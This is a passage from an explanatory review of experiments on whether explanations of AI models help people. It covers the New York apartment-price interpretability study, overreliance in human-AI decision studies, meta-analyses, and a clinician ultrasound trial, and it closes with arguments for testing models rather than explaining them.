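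Hiding the class names doesn't solve the problem. A judge choosing between "Class 0" and "Class 1" can no longer rely on prior knowledge about surgeons, so it needs the explanation. But the explanation that helps it most is then one that reveals which class is which. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that did only this, for example by linking Class 0 with "surgeon". It beat every real method, even though it contained nothing about how the classifier made its decisions. They recommend using this explanation as a baseline in future tests, testing more of the cases that the classifier gets wrong, and using several judges.

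They don't claim that judges ignore explanations altogether, and their results don't transfer directly to Hong and Roth's experiment, in which explanations made a large difference to the judges. But those judges could still take a related shortcut. An explanation from GPT-4 contains facts about school lunches or dangerous jobs, and a judge could use those facts to answer the altered question itself. If GPT-4 usually answers correctly, the judge will predict its answers better without learning anything about GPT-4. Researchers could check this by giving some judges the same facts from another source, such as the supporting Wikipedia paragraph that the dataset includes for each question. If that paragraph improved the predictions as much as GPT-4's explanation did, it would suggest that judges learned about the subject of the question from the explanation, and little about the model.

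## The apartment-price experiment: whether explanations improve people's judgment

Predicting a model's answers is a useful test of understanding, but people usually use models to help them judge something else, such as what an apartment is worth or what illness a patient has. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether seeing inside a model improves such judgments. In four experiments, 3,800 people in the United States estimated the prices of New York apartments, and most of these people had a model's help.

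### Open and hidden versions of the same model

Participants saw eight facts about each apartment, including its size, its number of bedrooms and its distance from the subway. The smaller of two models used only two of them:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet - $260,000

The larger model kept these terms and added one for each of the other six facts. The two models' prices, rounded to the nearest $100,000, were the same for all but one of the apartments.

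In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had a model that was either small or large, and either open (with its formula on the screen) or hidden. The fifth had no model. The open and hidden versions of each model predicted the same prices, so any difference between those groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

Each participant practised on ten apartments and saw the true price after each one. They then priced twelve new apartments without feedback. Participants with a model first guessed what it would predict (a forward simulation test), then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the selling price.

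On the ten ordinary apartments in the test, people who saw the small open formula were much better than everyone else at predicting the model's price estimates. People who saw the large open formula did worse than anyone else, including those whose model was hidden.

People estimated apartment prices more accurately when they had a model to help them. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports average errors for one sample from this research of $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with a model and $200,000 for the model alone. On average, participants would have done better to copy the model's prices than to adjust them. But participants who were shown a short formula followed its predictions no more closely than those who were given a longer, hidden one.

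### One bedroom and three bathrooms

The last two apartments in the test had unusual layouts. The researchers had invented one of them, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The small formula gives

$350,000 × 3 + $1,000 × 726 - $260,000 = $1,516,000

With one bathroom, the price would be $816,000, so the formula adds $700,000 for two extra bathrooms that a one-bedroom home hardly needs. People who saw the open model could work this out from its formula, but on average they corrected the price less than people whose model was hidden.

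The other apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The small model priced it at $1,190,000, but it had sold for $649,000. The groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved away from the model's price. People without a model made better estimates than people with one, which suggests that the model's wrong price had pulled people's estimates towards it.

Participants might have been unfamiliar with Manhattan prices, so in a second experiment with 750 people, the researchers divided the prices by ten to make them more typical of the United States. The results were nearly the same, and people with an open model again corrected its prediction for the three-bathroom apartment less.

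### Whether too much information was the cause

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all the apartments before they knew there would be a model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. This let the researchers calculate the weight of advice:

|final estimate - first estimate| / |model's prediction - first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight was not significantly higher for the small open model than for the large hidden one. But this time, people with an open model corrected the predictions for the unusual apartments about as well as people with a hidden one.

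Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload. The numbers in the formula may have distracted people from the apartment itself in the first two experiments, whereas pricing it beforehand made them look at it. Another possible cause they saw was that people in those two experiments had guessed the model's prediction just before giving their own price. Those who could see the small formula guessed well, so when the model priced an apartment too high, their guess was high too and may have influenced their own estimate.

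The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the guessing step and used only the small model. Half the participants saw a warning whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people with the open model again stayed closer to the model's excessive prices. With the warning, people corrected the prices more, and the difference between the open and hidden models was no longer significant.

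This result fits the overload theory but doesn't prove it. A formula with two terms is not much information, so people may instead have found the price more convincing because they could see how it was calculated. A warning could have overcome that too. Either way, it seems sensible to flag unusual cases, ask people for their own estimate first, and hide the formula until they want it, as the researchers suggest. They tested only linear price models on members of the public, so results might differ for experts or other kinds of model.

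### Explanations that make wrong advice convincing

When a model is more accurate than its users, an explanation can improve their results just by persuading them to defer to the model. Bansal and colleagues found that this could account for the apparent benefit of explanations in earlier studies. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI that explained its answers, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

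They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that people had to work out when to accept its advice. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The table shows the results for beer reviews.

| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence | 89% |
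| People who also saw LIME highlight the words behind the answer | 88% |

People and the AI together did better than either alone on all three tasks, but explanations never helped significantly more than a simple confidence score. For the reviews, one of the researchers also highlighted phrases by hand, and these highlights did not help significantly more than the automatic ones.

On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Researchers call accepting wrong AI advice overreliance, and it can cancel out the benefit of explanations. The AI got 42 of the 50 beer reviews right and 8 wrong. Suppose explanations raise people's acceptance of right answers from 90% to 92%, and of wrong answers from 30% to 40%. The average person gains 0.84 correct answers and loses 0.8, so their score barely changes,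 even though they catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

Book reviews were an exception, where explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, so they may have learned to be wary of it.

Explanations may also fail because they add nothing new. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) analysed two earlier experiments from this angle. It found that explanations improved people's ability to spot deceptive text, but gave them very little new information for judging whether a text was positive. For example, people reading a beer review can tell that "delicious" is praise without having the word highlighted.

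### When checking is easier than doing the task

Explanations can reduce overreliance if they make mistakes easy to find. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) showed this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

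The highlighted path reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but not clearly in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the difference by how much work the path saves. Solving a small maze takes about as much effort as checking the AI's path, but in a large maze, checking whether the highlighted line crosses a wall is far easier than finding the way out.

They tested this account by changing the costs and the rewards:

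- When the path was a written list of directions, such as "left, up, right", it was tedious to check. People overrelied about as much as they did with no explanation.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version.
- When the bonus for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents, people overrelied less.

A maze is an unusually good subject for an explanation because an unbroken path proves that the answer is right, which most explanations don't do. A loan officer who reads that high debt lowered an applicant's score by 0.25 still doesn't know whether the applicant would have repaid. Participants in the apartment experiments could check the formula's arithmetic, but the price could be wrong even when the arithmetic was right.

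### The average effect of an explanation

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people sorted cases into categories. The effects are standardised mean differences, which divide the gap between two groups' average scores by how much individual scores vary.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
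| AI advice with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | -0.01 to 0.15 |

An effect of 0.52 means, roughly, that a randomly chosen person given AI advice with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person without help 64% of the time. An effect of 0.09 means that someone given both would outscore someone given the advice alone about 53% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice. The studies with the weakest methods found the largest effect of explanations, 0.28.

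Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals -0.02. These studies measured how accurately people made decisions themselves, so counterfactuals could still be useful for other purposes, such as telling a refused customer what would have changed the decision.

A newer analysis is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find 420 papers on people working with generative AI, which includes chatbots, and combine their results. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI explained itself. But those experiments also differed from the others in their tasks and participants, so the explanations may not have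 caused the larger gain.

Explanations may work better when people find out whether their decisions were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, examined this in 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro's team. They compared people who had AI help with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. With explanations but no feedback, the effect was -0.31, meaning that people with AI help did worse. With explanations and feedback, it was 0.3, but the interval ran from -0.18 to 0.48 and the estimate was based on only 24 results.

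The idea is plausible, because people who never learn the true prices can't discover where a formula fails. But none of the 74 studies varied the feedback to test its effect. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and adding explanations to a confidence score still didn't help.

Language models can write fluent explanations for any decision, but these explanations have the same problems. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only an AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was about the same when people also saw neutral explanations, and lower when the explanations were written to persuade.

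Training a language model on people's actual decisions may produce more useful explanations. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this by asking people to tell human writing from AI writing. With the new explanations, people were right 63.8% of the time. None of the five other kinds of explanation raised their accuracy on AI-written texts above 50%. With ordinary explanations, a language model standing in for a participant scored 76.4%, while real people scored close to chance. Testing explanations only on AI stand-ins would therefore have been misleading here too.

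### Doctors and sonographers

Many of these experiments used online workers, who may care less about the answer and know less about the task than professionals do. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and a doctor training in obstetrics to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The participants assessed 65 images without AI help, 65 with a model's prediction, and 65 with both a prediction and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of earlier scans.

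| Who estimated | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 days |
| Clinicians with predictions | 15.7 days |
| Clinicians with predictions and explanations | 14.3 days |
| Model alone | 9.4 days |

The predictions helped a great deal. The further gain of 1.4 days with explanations was not statistically significant, but with only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Because every participant saw the explanations last, practice could account for some of the gain.

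Individual results varied widely around the average. One clinician agreed with the model 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some people made larger errors with explanations than without. Those who said the explanations had helped tended to be the ones who improved. In Baer and colleagues' heat-map experiment, by contrast, participants' ratings were of little use in identifying who had failed to learn.

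Underreliance was a bigger problem than overreliance in this trial. With explanations, clinicians ignored the model when it was closer to the truth than they were about twice as often as they followed it when it was further away. An explanation that only made them more sceptical of the model would probably have made their estimates worse.

Reviews of medical studies reach different conclusions. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counted 13 studies of how explanations affect performance, of which 5 found an improvement, 6 found no effect and 2 found harm. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies, but some of those improvements came from giving doctors an AI and its explanations together, so they can't be attributed to the explanations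 alone.

Experts may also use explanations to decide which cases to leave to the AI. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which some experts received an explanation of an AI's general logic before making a series of predictions. Those experts became better at judging their own ability, and handed tasks to the AI more often and more effectively. An experiment that required people to answer every question themselves would have missed this improvement in their decisions.

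### Feeling, predicting and deciding

An explanation can make people feel that they understand a model, help them predict its outputs, or help them make better decisions with it. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others.

| Change in what people saw | Feeling | Predicting the model | Deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open price formula instead of a large hidden one | More confidence in the model in one experiment, no difference in another | Much better | No clear difference on ordinary apartments |
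| Hand-picked highlights added to the AI's confidence, beer reviews | 70% found the AI useful, compared with 57% | Not tested | No clear difference |
| Explanations added to predictions, ultrasound | Slightly more confidence in their own estimates | Not tested | No clear difference |

Trust is another feeling researchers often measure. The meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) found that people tend to trust explainable systems more, although results varied widely between studies. More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), explanations increased people's understanding and trust, which the researchers think is partly why people also relied on the AI too much.

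Being able to predict a model's output can even make it harder to judge whether that output is right. The participants who best predicted the price of the three-bathroom apartment knew what the formula would produce, but they still had to recognise that nobody would pay that much. Prediction matters more to a regulator who wants to know how a lender will treat a certain kind of applicant, because the regulator is trying to find out what the model will output.

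### Testing instead of explaining

If explanations seldom improve decisions, a hospital might do better to spend its money on testing. The philosopher Alex John London argues for this using examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had seen that it worked, and plausible theories about how treatments work have often misled them. Another philosopher, Maya Krishnan, argues that people usually want explanations as a means to other goals, such as safety or fairness, which they can often pursue directly. For example, a lender can compare its model's error rates for men and women without understanding the model's parameters.

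Nicolson and colleagues cite a similar view that "rigorous internal and external validation" serves the goals of explainability more directly. External validation means testing a model on data from elsewhere, such as another hospital. Their results give this view some support, since the predictions reduced clinicians' errors by 7.8 days and the explanations reduced them by 1.4 days, though the second effect is uncertain. Unlike a good test, a convincing explanation can also make a poor model look trustworthy.

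The best argument for explanations is that they can reveal faults that tests miss. One such fault was the pneumonia model's asthma rule, which improved its test score. Records from another hospital would probably have contained the same pattern, so testing on them would not have exposed the fault either. A trial in which doctors followed the model's advice could have exposed it, but the doctors would have had to send asthmatic patients home.

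The apartment experiments are a less serious example. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the one-bedroom apartments with extra bathrooms because they could see from the formula that the model would overprice them. Testing the model on ten ordinary apartments would not have revealed the problem. If the model had been hidden, the researchers would first have had to suspect that it gave bathrooms too much weight.

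Hundreds of participants saw the same formula as the researchers, but corrected its mistake less than people who couldn't see it. The researchers were looking for the model's weaknesses and had time to study it, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another. This is a good reason for a hospital or lender to have experts read a model before anyone uses it, in addition to testing it. It doesn't justify showing the formula to every doctor or loan officer unless a trial shows that they make better decisions with it.
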